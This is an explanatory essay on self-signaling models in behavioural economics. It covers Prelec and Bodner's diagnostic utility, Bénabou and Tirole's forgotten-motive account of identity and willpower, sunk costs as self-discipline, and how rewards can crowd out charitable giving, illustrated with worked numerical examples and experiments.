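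Now nobody gambles, so no one can stand out by betting less. A $10 bet would suggest a strong taste for gambling, since people with a strong taste gain more from it. People who could have enjoyed a harmless $10 bet give it up, and nobody learns anything about their own taste. A rigid personal rule is thus a case of pooling, a term from the study of signals to other people.

The size of a lapse matters little. Prelec and Bodner note that taking one dollar from a church collection plate shows that a person is a thief as clearly as taking the whole plate. They also compare the strictest rules to compulsive hand-washing, where washing never proves that one's hands are clean but not washing proves that they are dirty.

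Prelec and Bodner work out the effect of stricter standards using the example of Tom, a man who is offered casual sex. The temptation he feels is the sum of his general appetite for such encounters and the chemistry on this occasion. Each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and he can't tell how much of the temptation comes from each. He wants to find that his appetite is low, and his best guess beforehand is 0.5.

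If he gives in whenever the temptation is above 0.5, which happens seven times in eight, abstaining lowers his estimate of his appetite to 0.17, while giving in raises it only to 0.55. If he gives in only when the temptation is above 1.5, which happens one time in eight, abstaining lowers the estimate only to 0.45, while giving in raises it to 0.83. So the better he expects himself to behave, the less abstaining improves his view of himself and the more giving in worsens it.

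The wish for good news makes Tom abstain more often. Suppose the encounter's other drawbacks amount to 0.5, and he gives the news about his appetite the same weight as the temptation. Without the news, he would abstain 12.5% of the time. With true interpretation, he resists any temptation below about 0.84, so he abstains about 35% of the time.

Another man in the example, Harry, doesn't mind having the appetite and worries only about how often he will give in to it. Strict standards reassure him. If he gives in only when the temptation is above 1.5, he should expect to give in on a third of similar future occasions, even after a lapse. If he gives in at anything above 0.5, he should expect to give in about two-thirds of the time, even after abstaining. A strict rule can therefore reassure someone who worries about their conduct while making someone who worries about their character more anxious.

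The model is not a complete theory of self-control, for two reasons. Tom and Harry do whatever has the highest total utility, so it doesn't explain why resisting temptation takes effort, as Prelec and Bodner acknowledge. The wish for good news can also discourage sensible behaviour. Their example is a single person who puts off joining a dating service because signing up would feel like admitting failure.

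### Pledges as cheap good news

A person who promises to give money if called upon learns something about themselves immediately, but may never have to pay. If there is a one in ten chance that the charity will collect, an unkind person's expected loss in the giving example falls from 2 points to 0.2, and a kind person's expected gain falls from 1 to 0.1. What the promise reveals about the person doesn't have to shrink in the same way.

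An unkind person for whom L is only 1 would never give outright, because even complete certainty of being kind wouldn't be worth the 2 points they would lose. But they will pledge. Even if everyone pledges, so that pledging is no evidence of kindness, staying 50% sure of being kind is worth 0.5 points, and they lose only 0.2 by pledging. Someone who cared only about outcomes would still refuse, because pledging reduces the loss to a tenth but doesn't eliminate it.

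Bodner tested this by asking people to pledge money to charity and varying the stated chance that they would have to pay. People who thought they were not altruistic enough responded more to this chance than others did, and were relatively more generous when it was small. Prelec and Bodner's interpretation is that these people were gaining self-esteem from pledges they would probably not have to pay.

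The result fits the model well. The people whose pledges changed most seem to have wanted to be kinder than they were, whereas people who are happy to give don't need to wait until giving costs less. But a pledge that is unlikely to be carried out is also an easy way to impress an experimenter, and people who feel that they fall short may be especially keen to impress. Bodner also couldn't randomly assign people to be dissatisfied with their own altruism, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

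The model predicts that some people will break a pledge that isn't binding, because they get the good news about themselves when they promise but don't face the full cost until the charity asks for the money. Prelec and Bodner explain broken resolutions the same way. People resolve to start a diet next month because the resolution is good news today and the hunger is still far off.

Kind people should also pledge more when they might not have to pay. In the earlier example with an onlooker, unkind people would pay up to $3 to be seen as certainly kind, so a $5 gift set kind people apart. If the charity collects only half of all pledges, a $5 pledge costs $2.50 on average, so unkind people will make it too. Kind people must now pledge more than $6 to stand out. *Ex-ante Commitments to "Give if you Win" Exceed Donations After a Win* (Kellner, Reinstein and Riener, 2018) derives this prediction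 from a signaling model. In its five experiments, people committed 25% more of a possible lottery prize before the draw than winners gave afterwards, though winners' reluctance to part with money they already thought of as theirs could also explain the difference.

### Guessing the gender of Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec extended the model from acts to statements. They describe a doctoral student who had little to show for about six years of work, but announced at a party that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend said that she never would, she threw a glass of sherry at him. Perhaps she took her own words at face value and fully believed them. Or perhaps she only half believed them and couldn't bear to say the opposite. A struggling student may get little comfort from saying that she will finish on time, but she would be entirely convinced if she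 said that she won't.

To study both possibilities, they showed 100 Korean characters to 85 Princeton students who didn't know Korean. The students classified each character as more male-like or more female-like and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They earned two cents each time they agreed with the majority of an earlier group, but got no feedback on their answers.

The students then saw the same characters in a different order. This time they had to guess whether each character would be male or female before seeing it, and then classify it as they had earlier. The guess and the classification could each earn two cents. Some students could also win a $40 bonus for being among the three most accurate at classifying, and the others for being among the three most accurate at guessing.

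A student who has just guessed "male" and sees a rather feminine character must either admit the guess was bad or decide that the character looks male after all. Calling it male lets the student keep believing they might win the bonus for guessing. But it will probably cost them two cents, and it can't make the guess correct, because the earlier group had already settled the answers.

The model shows when this belief is worth the money. Let *c* be the value of a correct classification and *a* the value of a correct guess, including its effect on the student's hopes for the bonus. Suppose the student guessed male but is sure deep down that the character is female. Calling it male loses *c*. If the student always confirms their guesses and knows it, confirming this one leaves them 50% sure that it was right, whereas calling the character female would take them to zero. The difference is worth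 λ × *a* × 0.5, so they will always confirm their guesses if λ is greater than 2*c*/*a*. Self-deception should therefore increase with the reward for guessing and decrease with the reward for classifying.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec counted how often students changed their original classification to match their guess. Because people also change their minds at random, the researchers compared this with how often students changed a classification away from their guess. Students with the bonus for classifying changed towards their guess on 18.3% of trials and away from it on 11.7%. For students with the bonus for guessing, the figures were 23.4% and 8.6%, which widened the gap from 6.6 to 14.8 percentage points. The share of students whose own answers showed a statistically significant bias towards their guesses rose from 53% to 73%.

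The bias reduced accuracy. The 30 most biased students were the most accurate at first, agreeing with the earlier group 66.2% of the time, but they fell to 62.8% in the second round. The least biased students rose from 61.5% to 62.3%.

Moderately biased students, who confirmed 63% of their guesses, became more confident after confirming one. The most biased students, who confirmed 76%, did not, but they tended to lose confidence when they admitted a wrong guess. They also confirmed their guesses unusually quickly. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think that the moderate group believed their own answers. The most biased students presumably realised that nobody guesses coin flips correctly three times out of four, and kept confirming their guesses because admitting to an average score meant giving up on the $40.

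The effect of the bonus is the stronger part of this evidence, because the experiment varied the bonus directly. But there is a simpler explanation. A student who has just pressed the key for "male" may be inclined to press it again, and students with no bonus for careful classification have less reason to resist. This would produce more changes towards the guess and fewer away from it, as the experiment found.

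The evidence about the two kinds of self-deception is weaker. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec didn't measure whether the students knew they were biased, and grouped the students by how biased their answers turned out to be. Only 20 students were in the moderate group, and the groups' average confidence ratings did not differ significantly. The good news was also about winning $40, so the experiment tests how people might fool themselves but doesn't show that they do it to feel kind.

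### The objection from a lifetime of evidence

By middle age, most people have had hundreds of chances to be kind, so giving one more coin should hardly change how kind they think they are. Suppose again that kind people give on half of their walks past a beggar and unkind people on a tenth of them. Someone who started out 60% sure of being kind and has given on 10 of their last 20 walks should now be about 99.998% sure. Walking past tonight without giving would lower that only to 99.996%, so they have little reason to give a coin just to prevent the drop.

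Prelec and Bodner accept that actions would eventually lose most of their diagnostic value if people remembered all their earlier choices, and their model of Tom and Harry assumes that people don't. They argue that people often ignore the long-run record and give too much weight to their latest performance, such as a bad lecture, and they know of no evidence that people care less about such signals as they age. The point about the lecture is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with true interpretation, in which people weigh the evidence of their own acts perfectly. It seems rather convenient to assume that a person forgets past gifts but correctly discounts the latest one for mixed motives.

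The model has a better reply, at least for true interpretation: a long record of good deeds may contain very little evidence. If everyone gives because refusing would be damning, each gift leaves the giver's belief exactly where it was. In the worked example with L at 3, a first gift makes a person two-thirds sure that they are kind. The next time they meet a beggar, the threshold for universal giving is 2 ÷ 2/3 = 3, so from then on everyone who gave before can keep giving. Twenty years later they are still only two-thirds sure, and a single refusal would still settle the matter. (This assumes that they take each decision on its own, without planning ahead.)

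That reply doesn't work for people who take their acts at face value. The first gift makes them certain of their kindness, so they must somehow come to doubt it again before another gift can reassure them. It also doesn't work where kind people often refuse, as they do on the empty street, because each choice then gives some information about a person's kindness, and this evidence accumulates.

The objection is therefore strongest for small, familiar acts and weakest for unusual ones. Someone who has given coins to a hundred beggars may still have no idea whether they would give a kidney to a stranger. People may also believe that their character can change, in which case a gift made ten years ago is weak evidence that they are kind now.

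## Bénabou and Tirole on forgotten motives and identity

A woman who gave $200 to a flood appeal three years ago may still have the receipt but no longer know whether pictures of the flood moved her or she just wanted to feel generous. She learned nothing from the gift when she made it, because she knew why she was giving, but it is now some of the best evidence she has about how much she cares.

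Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole based their account of self-signaling on this kind of forgetting. A person who expects to forget their motive has a reason to act well now, because they will later have only the deed to judge themselves by. This gives a different answer to Elster's worry that an act chosen as evidence of good character stops being evidence of it. Bodner and Prelec had to assume that one part of the mind never learns what the part that acts knows, but Bénabou and Tirole need only assume that a person knows their motive today and later forgets it.

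### Why deeds outlast motives

In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) give two main reasons why people can't simply remember their motives. One is that strong feelings are hard to recall once they have passed. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found that patients' moment-to-moment reports during painful medical procedures differed systematically from their later judgements of the whole experience. The other reason is that deeds often leave a record, but nobody can check a memory of a feeling. People who wish their motives had been better can therefore revise the motive more easily than the deed, and there is evidence that people do tend to remember things in their own favour.

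The evidence on memory for feelings mostly concerns pain, hunger and craving, so it supports an account of willpower better than an account of kindness. Bénabou and Tirole quote George Loewenstein's view that the brain stores such feelings less well than it stores words. Someone who thinks "I'm only doing this to feel good about myself" has put their motive into words, so they might remember it well.

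The two accounts of self-signaling differ as follows:

| | Bodner and Prelec | Bénabou and Tirole |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the signal | The part of the person that makes the choice | The person at the time of the choice |
| Who receives it | The part that judges the choice, at the same moment | The same person, later |
| What the receiver can't see | The person's type | The type and motive that the person once knew |
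| When the news arrives | Immediately | Once the motive has faded |
| What should weaken the signal | Already being sure of one's type | A good record of one's motives |

A diary could help to test the difference. If people wrote down exactly why they were about to give, and knew they would reread it, Bénabou and Tirole's account implies that they would have less reason to give for the sake of their self-image. On Bodner and Prelec's account the diary wouldn't matter in the same way, because the writer doesn't have access to the hidden type in the first place. (In practice, writing about one's motives might also make people think harder about them, which would complicate the test.)

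The cold-water experiment fits Bodner and Prelec's account more easily. The students denied having tried to change their tolerance soon after taking their arms out of the water, so for Bénabou and Tirole's account to apply, they would have had to forget their motive within minutes. The account works better for things people do with the future in mind, such as keeping a souvenir or finishing a marathon.

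One objection is that people already have a lifetime of evidence about their own values. Bénabou and Tirole can't answer that people neglect this long-run record, because their account requires people to remember their deeds. They could answer that memories of deeds also fade, but more slowly than memories of motives.

### Lapses as precedents

*Willpower and Personal Rules* applies the idea to temptation. For example, a weak-willed smoker will face the same craving today and tomorrow. Holding out all day brings 4 points more in later health than giving in this afternoon, but during the craving it feels like a loss of 5 points. If only today mattered, the smoker would give in.

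Giving in today also affects tomorrow. If the smoker remembers giving in, they will see no point in trying and will light up at breakfast. If they don't remember a lapse, they will try again and at least get through the morning, which is worth 2 points. With an 80% chance of remembering, a smoker who gives in today can expect to lose 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points tomorrow. That is more than the 1 point they would gain today, so they hold out. With a 40% chance of remembering, the expected loss is only 0.8 points, so they smoke.

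The smoker must also be unable to remember how strong the craving felt. Otherwise they would know tomorrow that their will was weak, whether or not they smoked today. And they need some confidence to begin with, because someone who is almost sure that their will is weak won't try again tomorrow even if they resist today.

An experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, gives some support to the idea that people treat choices as precedents. For each participant, the researchers found a smaller sum that the person would take today over a larger sum in six days. They then told participants that they would face the same choice four more times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose differently each time. A third of the participants switched to the larger, later sum. When the researchers also suggested that today's choice was the best guide to the later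 ones, 46% switched, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Those who switched may have been protecting their confidence in their own patience, or they may just have found the larger total more striking when they thought about five payments together.

In the model, outside control can leave people less able to control themselves. A child whose parents never allow sweets learns nothing about their own willpower from not eating them, and may grow up without the confidence to try resisting them. The same reasoning applies to a child whose parents always make them share.

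Fear of a bad precedent can also make people too strict with themselves. Bénabou and Tirole find that this is more likely when people have little confidence in themselves and can't easily verify their excuses. If someone can't be sure later that they skipped a run because they were ill, they may go running with a fever. Some people seem to know that their rules are too strict. In a study by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson, participants chose which prize they would get if they won, and about a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage over cash of equal or greater value. They explained that they would have spent the cash on something sensible, such as rent.

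### A good deed that pays only if the motive fades

Bénabou and Tirole's *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011) extends the idea from willpower to morality, religion and loyalty to a group. It treats beliefs about oneself as assets, which people can build up, protect and draw on. Simplified to a single choice, the timing is as follows:

1. The person feels how much they care about something, and decides whether to make a sacrifice for it.
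2. Time passes. They remember what they did, but there is some chance, *f*, that they no longer know how much they cared.
3. If they have forgotten, they judge how much they care from what they did. They then enjoy, or suffer from, the resulting view of themselves.

If L is the value of being sure that one is kind, a person will give to improve their self-image when:

f × L × [P(kind | gives) − P(kind | refuses)] > net cost of giving

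The chance of forgetting multiplies everything on the left, because a person who remembers their motive has nothing to learn from the deed.

Suppose again that half of all people are kind, and that giving is worth 1 point to a kind person and −2 to an unkind one, leaving self-image aside. Let L be 5. With a 20% chance of forgetting, an unkind person can expect to gain at most 0.2 × 5 = 1 point in self-image by giving, so they refuse. With a 90% chance, everyone gives. A giver who has forgotten why they gave is then only 50% sure of being kind, but a refusal would look like proof of unkindness. An unkind person therefore expects to gain 0.9 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.25 points in self-image by giving, which is more than the 2 points they lose.

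These calculations match those in Bodner and Prelec's model with true interpretation, except that *f* × L replaces L. Observing who gives therefore can't show which account is right. To find out, a researcher would have to change how well people expect to remember their motives.

### Why the uncertain invest most

In the giving example, kind people would give even if nobody cared about self-image, but many good deeds are more demanding. Suppose the deed is spending a night collecting money on a freezing street, which leaves kind people 1 point worse off and unkind people 2 points worse off. With L at 5 and an 80% chance of forgetting, being sure of one's kindness is worth an expected 4 points.

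Whether people go now depends on how kind they would later think they were without any evidence from that night:

- If they would be 10% sure, only about 20% of people go. A night of collecting can't do much for such a poor reputation if many unkind people go too.
- If they would be 60% sure, everyone goes. Kind people would go to prove themselves, and unkind people can't afford to stand out.
- If they would be 90% sure, nobody has to go. Proving one's kindness would add only 0.4 points, which isn't worth a night in the cold even to a kind person.

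(At 90%, a pattern in which everyone goes would also be stable, but both types are better off when nobody does.)

So investment in an identity first rises and then falls as people become more confident of it. This fits the zeal of converts and adolescents, who have reason to hope that they belong but aren't sure. A threat to someone's identity can therefore either increase or reduce their investment in it. An insult that lowers a person's confidence from 90% to 60% could send them out to collect, whereas one that lowers it from 60% to 10% could make them give up.

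Here, people with the best opinion of themselves do the least, because a kind person might reasonably stay at home. The opposite was true in the moral placebo example, because every kind person there gave.

### Escalating commitment

A belief about oneself can be worth more to people who have already invested in it. Someone who thinks of themselves as devoted to their family has more to look forward to if they have many relatives, and a religious person who believes in heaven takes more comfort from that belief if they have kept the commandments. Bénabou and Tirole explain how this can lead people to invest more and more in an identity.

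Suppose half the volunteers at a shelter care about the people there and the other half don't. In an evening at the shelter, each volunteer makes one more friend there. Those who don't care lose 2 points by spending the evening there, while those who care lose nothing. Someone who is sure they care gets 1 point per friend from looking forward to the years ahead, and someone who is sure they don't care gets nothing. Each volunteer again has an 80% chance of forgetting their real feelings.

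A volunteer who doesn't care and has only one friend at the shelter will stay at home. Each evening there adds one friend, so even if going made them certain that they cared, it would be worth only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. With five friends there, the same volunteer will go even if everyone else does and the evening leaves them only 50% sure that they care, because going is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.4 points. Next time they will start with six friends and going will be worth 2.8 points, so each evening makes the next one harder to refuse.

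The volunteer has still learned nothing about whether they care. If the shelter had never asked for another evening, they would have stayed 50% sure without giving up the evening, and would be 1.6 points better off than they are after going. Bénabou and Henkel call such cases "identity traps" and suggest looking for them in overwork, compulsive religious ritual and political activism. But commitment can escalate for more ordinary reasons. Volunteers may enjoy the work more as they get better at it, or keep going because they don't want to let their friends down.

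### Taboos on thinking about a trade

Some people would refuse even to hear how much a newspaper would pay for a friend's secrets. This is puzzling if they only care about making the best choice, since they could listen to the offer and then say no. Bénabou and Tirole's explanation is that being willing to listen is already evidence of disloyalty.

Suppose the newspaper sends its offer in a sealed envelope. A loyal friend would accept only a huge sum, and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the envelope contains one. A disloyal friend would accept less, and has a 1 in 10 chance of finding enough. If accepting such an offer is worth 10 points to either friend, opening the envelope is worth 0.1 points to the loyal friend and 1 point to the disloyal one. Half of all friends are loyal, and being sure of one's loyalty is again worth 4 points after allowing for the chance of forgetting.

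If everyone opened the envelope, a loyal friend could leave it closed and give up almost nothing. Leaving it closed would therefore signal loyalty, so loyal friends would do it. Disloyal friends would then have to do the same, because by opening it they would lose 2 points of self-image for an expected gain of 1. Nobody looks in the end, and someone who did look and then turned the money down would still have shown curiosity about the price.

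The same reasoning could apply to a believer who avoids thinking about doubts, or to someone who won't consider what they would charge for a kidney. Bénabou and Henkel connect such taboos to *thought–action fusion*, a distortion common in obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel that thinking about a terrible act is as morally bad as doing it. But people may also refuse to look because they fear being tempted. If so, they should be happy to open the envelope once the offer has expired, whereas someone protecting their self-image might still prefer not to know.

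### Reasons for wanting a good self-image

In the examples so far, L was the value of thinking well of oneself. Bénabou and Henkel separate four sources of that value, and the source affects what people should do.

People may simply enjoy seeing themselves as generous or honest. This pleasure doesn't require much of a future, and Bénabou and Henkel point out that even people who are about to die care a lot about their dignity. If the value of this self-image comes instead from looking forward to the life a good person will have, it should shrink as that life gets shorter. It should also grow with whatever the person has invested, which is why anticipation, rather than pleasure, drives the escalation at the shelter.

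Self-discipline is a more practical reason to think well of oneself. A smoker who believes in their own willpower will try again to quit, so the belief is useful even if it gives them no pleasure. Someone with perfect willpower wouldn't need it. A person may also find it easier to persuade others of their kindness if they believe in it themselves, which makes self-signaling partly a preparation for social signaling.

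These differences affect whether a flattering belief does any good. Someone who overestimates their own altruism because the belief is pleasant may give more than they really want to. But if the belief helps them keep going with work they value, escalating commitment can leave them better off. Real cases usually involve several of these reasons. For example, an honest person can enjoy being honest and also expect it to improve their life.

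### Sunk costs as messages to a later self

Economists usually teach that people should ignore *sunk costs*, meaning costs they can no longer recover. If someone has bought a nonrefundable gym membership, the payment is no reason to go to the gym, but many people go because they have paid. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that this tendency might help people resist temptation, and that they might be unwise to take a pill that cured them of it.

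Hong and Zhao (2015), in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Disciplining Device*, developed a model in which people incur sunk costs partly to influence their later selves. A person starts a project, learns how likely it is to succeed, and can then do something costly that doesn't affect its chances. Later they remember the cost but not the chances, and must decide whether to carry on. The later self has *present bias*: it gives too much weight to immediate costs relative to future benefits.

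For example, suppose that getting fit is worth 100 points, and that people who keep going to the gym have either an 80% or a 40% chance of getting fit, depending on their type. The remaining effort takes away between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely. When planning ahead, someone with an 80% chance would want to continue whenever the effort takes away less than 80 points. But if they count future benefits at only half their value when the time comes, they will continue only when it takes away less than 40, even if they know their chances are good. If they think they have a 40% chance, they will continue only when it takes away less than 20.

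People with good chances therefore want their later selves to know it. In this example, being taken for someone with good chances rather than poor ones is worth 5 points to a person who really has them, but only 1 point to a person who doesn't, because that person gains less from carrying on. An unnecessary expense of 2 points, such as a fancier membership, is then worthwhile only for people with good chances. The later self sees the expense, correctly concludes that the chances are good, and is twice as likely to continue.

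Hong and Zhao's examples include gang members' painful tattoos and drafts of love letters. The earlier self could leave the later self an honest note if both wanted the same thing, but present bias makes them want different things. People with poor chances would then write an encouraging note too, so the later self would have no reason to trust it.

In *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011), sunk costs are informative even without a self-control problem. An oil company that has forgotten its forecast can infer from the money it spent on dry wells that the forecast must have been good. The company didn't drill the wells to inform its later self, though, which is why Hong and Zhao's gym member pays extra.

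*Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* (Hong, Huang and Zhao, 2019) added a laboratory experiment and extended the theory to people with milder present bias, for whom sunk costs can help earlier and later selves coordinate. The model predicts that people are more likely to continue after a higher sunk cost, and the experimental results were consistent with the theory. But people who hate waste would behave the same way. Hong and Zhao cite an observation that people take account of sunk costs they chose to incur but not of accidental ones. This helps separate the explanations because an accidental cost is just as wasteful but carries no information from an earlier self.

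### Identity as belief or as preference

George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton had introduced identity into economics in 2000 with a different approach, in which belonging to a group changes what a person wants. The group has norms for its members' behaviour, and members feel worse when they break them. Economists have used this idea to study subjects such as gender roles, workplaces and attitudes to immigration. In some versions, people choose which group to identify with, and so partly choose their own preferences. According to Bénabou and Henkel, people choose their preferences in Akerlof and Kranton's approach, whereas in Bénabou and Tirole's they choose their beliefs, within the limits that reality allows.

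A church might ask its members to give away a tenth of their income. In Akerlof and Kranton's approach, a member who gives only 5% feels bad because they have broken the norm, and the more strongly they identify with the church, the worse they feel. In Bénabou and Tirole's approach, the member feels bad because giving 5% suggests to them that their faith is weak, so a member whose faith has never been in doubt might give 5% without much worry, while a recent convert might give 15%.

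Bénabou and Tirole's approach can also explain why people would avoid information about themselves or forbid themselves certain thoughts. People who already know exactly what they value don't have this reason to do either. The approach doesn't require a group, since a person can want to be honest or disciplined without belonging to one.

The approaches overlap, as Bénabou and Henkel acknowledge. Society influences which traits people want to have, so an army and a university encourage pride in different things. People can also be unsure how much they would sacrifice for a group. If Akerlof and Kranton's church members have such doubts, their gifts become evidence about their own faith. A survey that asks members how strongly they identify with the church may not separate the two approaches, because "very strongly" could mean that the church matters a lot to them or that they are very sure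 they belong.

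## A model of how rewards spoil good deeds

If a church offered a shopping discount to every member who gave away a tenth of their income, some people would start giving for the discount, and the gift would become weaker evidence of faith. Psychologists call this loss of evidence about a person's motive the *overjustification effect*. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett proposed it in 1973, building on Bem's self-perception theory. They suggested that people who receive a reward for something they enjoy attribute their behaviour to the reward and conclude that they can't have enjoyed it much.

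People in Lepper and colleagues' account draw this conclusion afterwards. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole consider people who anticipate it. A member who gives partly to feel devout has less reason to give once the discount exists, so the discount could reduce giving. *Crowding out* is a fall in people's other motives caused by a reward or penalty. It can be partial, so that the reward still increases total motivation, or large enough that total motivation falls.

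### Three motives and two unknown traits

People in the model have an intrinsic motive (they care about the cause or enjoy helping), a material motive (they want the reward) and an image motive (they want to seem caring and not greedy). An onlooker sees what they do but not the mixture of motives behind it.

Suppose 60 people in 100 care about a charity and 40 don't, and 40% of each group are keen on money. Ignoring any effect on their image, a night of collecting in the cold leaves people who care 1 point worse off and everyone else 2 points worse off. Being seen as certainly caring, rather than certainly uncaring, is worth 1.2 points. The 60 who care therefore go, and the other 40 stay at home.

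The charity then offers a fee worth 3 points to people keen on money and nothing to anyone else. The 24 people who care and are keen on money still go, and 16 who don't care join them. If the other 36 who care went too, 60 of the 76 collectors would care, so collecting would make someone look only 79% likely to care. That is worth 0.95 points, less than the 1 point they lose by collecting, so these 36 stay at home.

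The charity now has 40 paid collectors instead of 60 unpaid ones. The share who care about the charity is 60% among both the collectors and the people at home, so collecting is no longer evidence that a person cares.

The fee backfires only because people differ both in how much they value it and in how much they care about the charity. If everyone valued the fee at 3 points, all 100 would go. If everyone cared equally about the charity, collecting would not be evidence of caring even without a fee, so the fee could not weaken that evidence.

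In the self-signaling version, the onlooker is the person's later self, who remembers the collecting and the fee but not the motives. The chance of forgetting the motives replaces the chance that someone sees the deed. The same equations cover people who can't tell their motives apart even when they act, which is equivalent to forgetting them immediately.

### How much people give at each level of reward

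People often decide how much to help as well as whether to help. Let *a* be the hours someone volunteers and *y* the reward per hour. The total cost of volunteering is k·a²/2, where *k* sets how quickly it becomes tiring, so an extra hour costs about k·a. People add hours until the next one costs as much as it brings them:

k·a = va + vy·y + image value of one more hour

Here *va* is how much the person cares about the cause and *vy* is how much they value money. Someone who knows the reward can work out the sum va + vy·y from the hours, but not how much of it comes from each trait. If the traits are independent and each follows a bell curve, the best estimate attributes this share of any difference from the average to caring:

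share = 1/(1 + t²y²)

The symbol *t* is the standard deviation of how much people value money divided by the standard deviation of how much they care. With no reward, the share is 1, and extra hours can only be a sign of caring. With *t* at 0.2 and a reward of 5, the share is a half. If *k* is 1, someone who volunteers 10 hours more than average then seems 5 points more caring than average, compared with 10 points when there is no reward.

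Let *m* be the value of seeming one point more caring. In the self-signaling version, it is the value of thinking oneself one point more caring, multiplied by the chance of forgetting one's motives. An extra hour raises the estimate by k times the share, so its image value is m·k/(1 + t²y²). Dividing everything by k gives the average number of hours:

a(y) = (va + vy·y)/k + m/(1 + t²y²)

In this formula, va and vy are averages for the whole population, and nobody minds looking greedy. One of Bénabou and Tirole's examples sets k = 1, va = 4, vy = 3, t = 0.2 and m = 44:

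| Reward per hour (y) | Hours if nobody cares about image (m = 0) | Extra hours for image (m = 44) | Total hours (m = 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| 1 | 7 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| 7 | 25 | 14.9 | 39.9 |
| 13 | 43 | 5.7 | 48.7 |

If nobody cares about image, each unit of reward adds 3 hours. If m is 44, a reward of 1 still helps slightly, because it adds 3 hours and takes away only 1.7. Between about 1 and 7, higher rewards reduce the total, which doesn't return to 48 until the reward is nearly 13. A charity that could afford a reward of only 5 would do better to offer nothing.

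With the other figures unchanged, raising the reward can reduce the total only if m is above about 23, and a reward can produce a lower total than no reward only if m is above 30. People with a high m volunteer the most when there is no reward and are also the most likely to cut back when one is offered. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why payment discouraged women but not men in a blood-donation experiment, assuming that women care more about seeming compassionate.

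The reward can still reduce volunteering when people care much more about the cause than in this illustrative example, where image accounts for 44 of the 48 unpaid hours, which seems like a lot. If va were 40 instead of 4, people would volunteer 84 hours unpaid, and a reward of 7 would still reduce that by about 8 hours.

The result is much more sensitive to t. If t is 0.1, a reward of 5 raises the total from 48 to 54 hours, and no increase in the reward reduces the total. People often remember whether they were short of money when they did a good deed, while an onlooker may not know. If they later remember this better than how much they cared, t will be smaller for self-image than for reputation, and rewards should spoil self-image less.

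The formula may also explain why charities thank donors with mugs and umbrellas. These gifts are cheap, which keeps y low, and people differ little in how much they want them, so t is low too.

### Small rewards and looking greedy

People may also dislike seeming greedy. Let *g* be how much it costs them to seem to value money one point more. The formula becomes:

a(y) = (va + vy·y)/k + (m − g·t²·y)/(1 + t²y²)

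In another of Bénabou and Tirole's examples, k, vy, m and g are all 1, va is 3 and t can be as high as 5, so people differ far more in how much they value money than in how much they care about the cause. With no reward, people volunteer 4 hours, and volunteering gives no information about how greedy they are. With a reward of 0.1 and t at 5, each extra hour makes a person seem 0.8 points more caring but 2 points greedier. Average hours fall to 1.9 and don't return to 4 until the reward reaches 1.6.

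If volunteers instead had to pay 0.1 per hour, extra hours would make them look less greedy, and the formula gives an average of 5.7 hours. So a charity in this position could get more help by charging its volunteers than by paying them.

Zero is the turning point only if people have nothing else to do with their time. If an hour of someone's time is worth $30, volunteering for $5 an hour is still clearly a sacrifice. Bénabou and Tirole therefore expect the sharp fall near the point where the reward begins to exceed the value of people's time. They suggest that laboratory experiments may have tested the wrong range of payments, because participants in the lab have no other way to earn money.

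The IZA World of Labor review *Incentives for prosocial activities* notes that some studies found negative effects for small rewards but not for larger ones. Both versions of the formula can produce this pattern, so it doesn't show whether people were protecting a reputation for caring or trying not to look greedy. People also may not always mind looking as if they want the reward. *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (2021) extends the model to include social norms about people's motives, which could explain why the same kind of incentive works in one setting and fails in another.

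### Publicity and refusing the reward

Charities can also reward people with publicity, such as a plaque or a name on a building. The more people who hear about a gift, the more it improves the giver's reputation. But onlookers know that some people care more than others about looking good, so they start to suspect that a well-publicised donor gave for the publicity. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that, once publicity is high, the total incentive it provides grows only with its cube root, so eight times as much publicity doubles the incentive. For self-image, the counterpart of publicity is anything that makes a deed easier to remember, such as a certificate on the wall. The owner will find the certificate less reassuring if they suspect that they volunteered to get it.

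A volunteer who doesn't want to seem greedy could refuse the fee, but this can also look like a bid for admiration. Suppose some volunteers care only about their image and others don't care about it at all. Only those who care about their image would refuse the money, so refusing would reveal that they were acting for show, and onlookers would have no reason to think them more caring than average. If volunteering for the fee still makes a good impression, these volunteers do better to take it and blend in with the rest.

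A secret payment would protect someone's reputation but not their self-image, because they would know about it themselves.

### Honour, stigma and norms

What a good deed shows about a person also depends on how many other people do it. Bénabou and Tirole use *honour* to mean how much more caring than average people seem if they act, and *stigma* to mean how much less caring than average they seem if they don't. The image gain from acting is the sum of the two.

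Suppose a town has 100 dog owners, each scored on how much they care about their neighbours. Ten score 0, 80 score 8 and 10 score 10, so the average is 7.4. Apart from any effect on image, cleaning up after a dog leaves an owner in these groups worse off by 12.5, 4.5 and 2.5 points respectively. Seeming one point more caring leaves an owner better off by 1 point.

If only the 10 most caring owners clean up, they average 10 and the others average 7.1. The image gain is 2.9 points, nearly all of it from honour, which is enough to motivate these 10 but not the 80 in the middle. If 90 owners clean up, they average 8.2 and the remaining 10 average 0. The gain is now 8.2 points, nearly all of it from avoiding stigma, which is enough to motivate the 80 in the middle too. Either pattern can last, so two towns with identical residents could have opposite norms.

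A fine can move the town from one norm to the other. If everyone dislikes fines equally, a fine equivalent to a loss of 1.7 points is enough to persuade the 80 people in the middle to clean up. The town could later abolish the fine because stigma would keep them cleaning up. Bénabou and Tirole expect penalties to work especially well against conduct that most people already avoid, such as crime, because social pressure adds to the penalties' effect.

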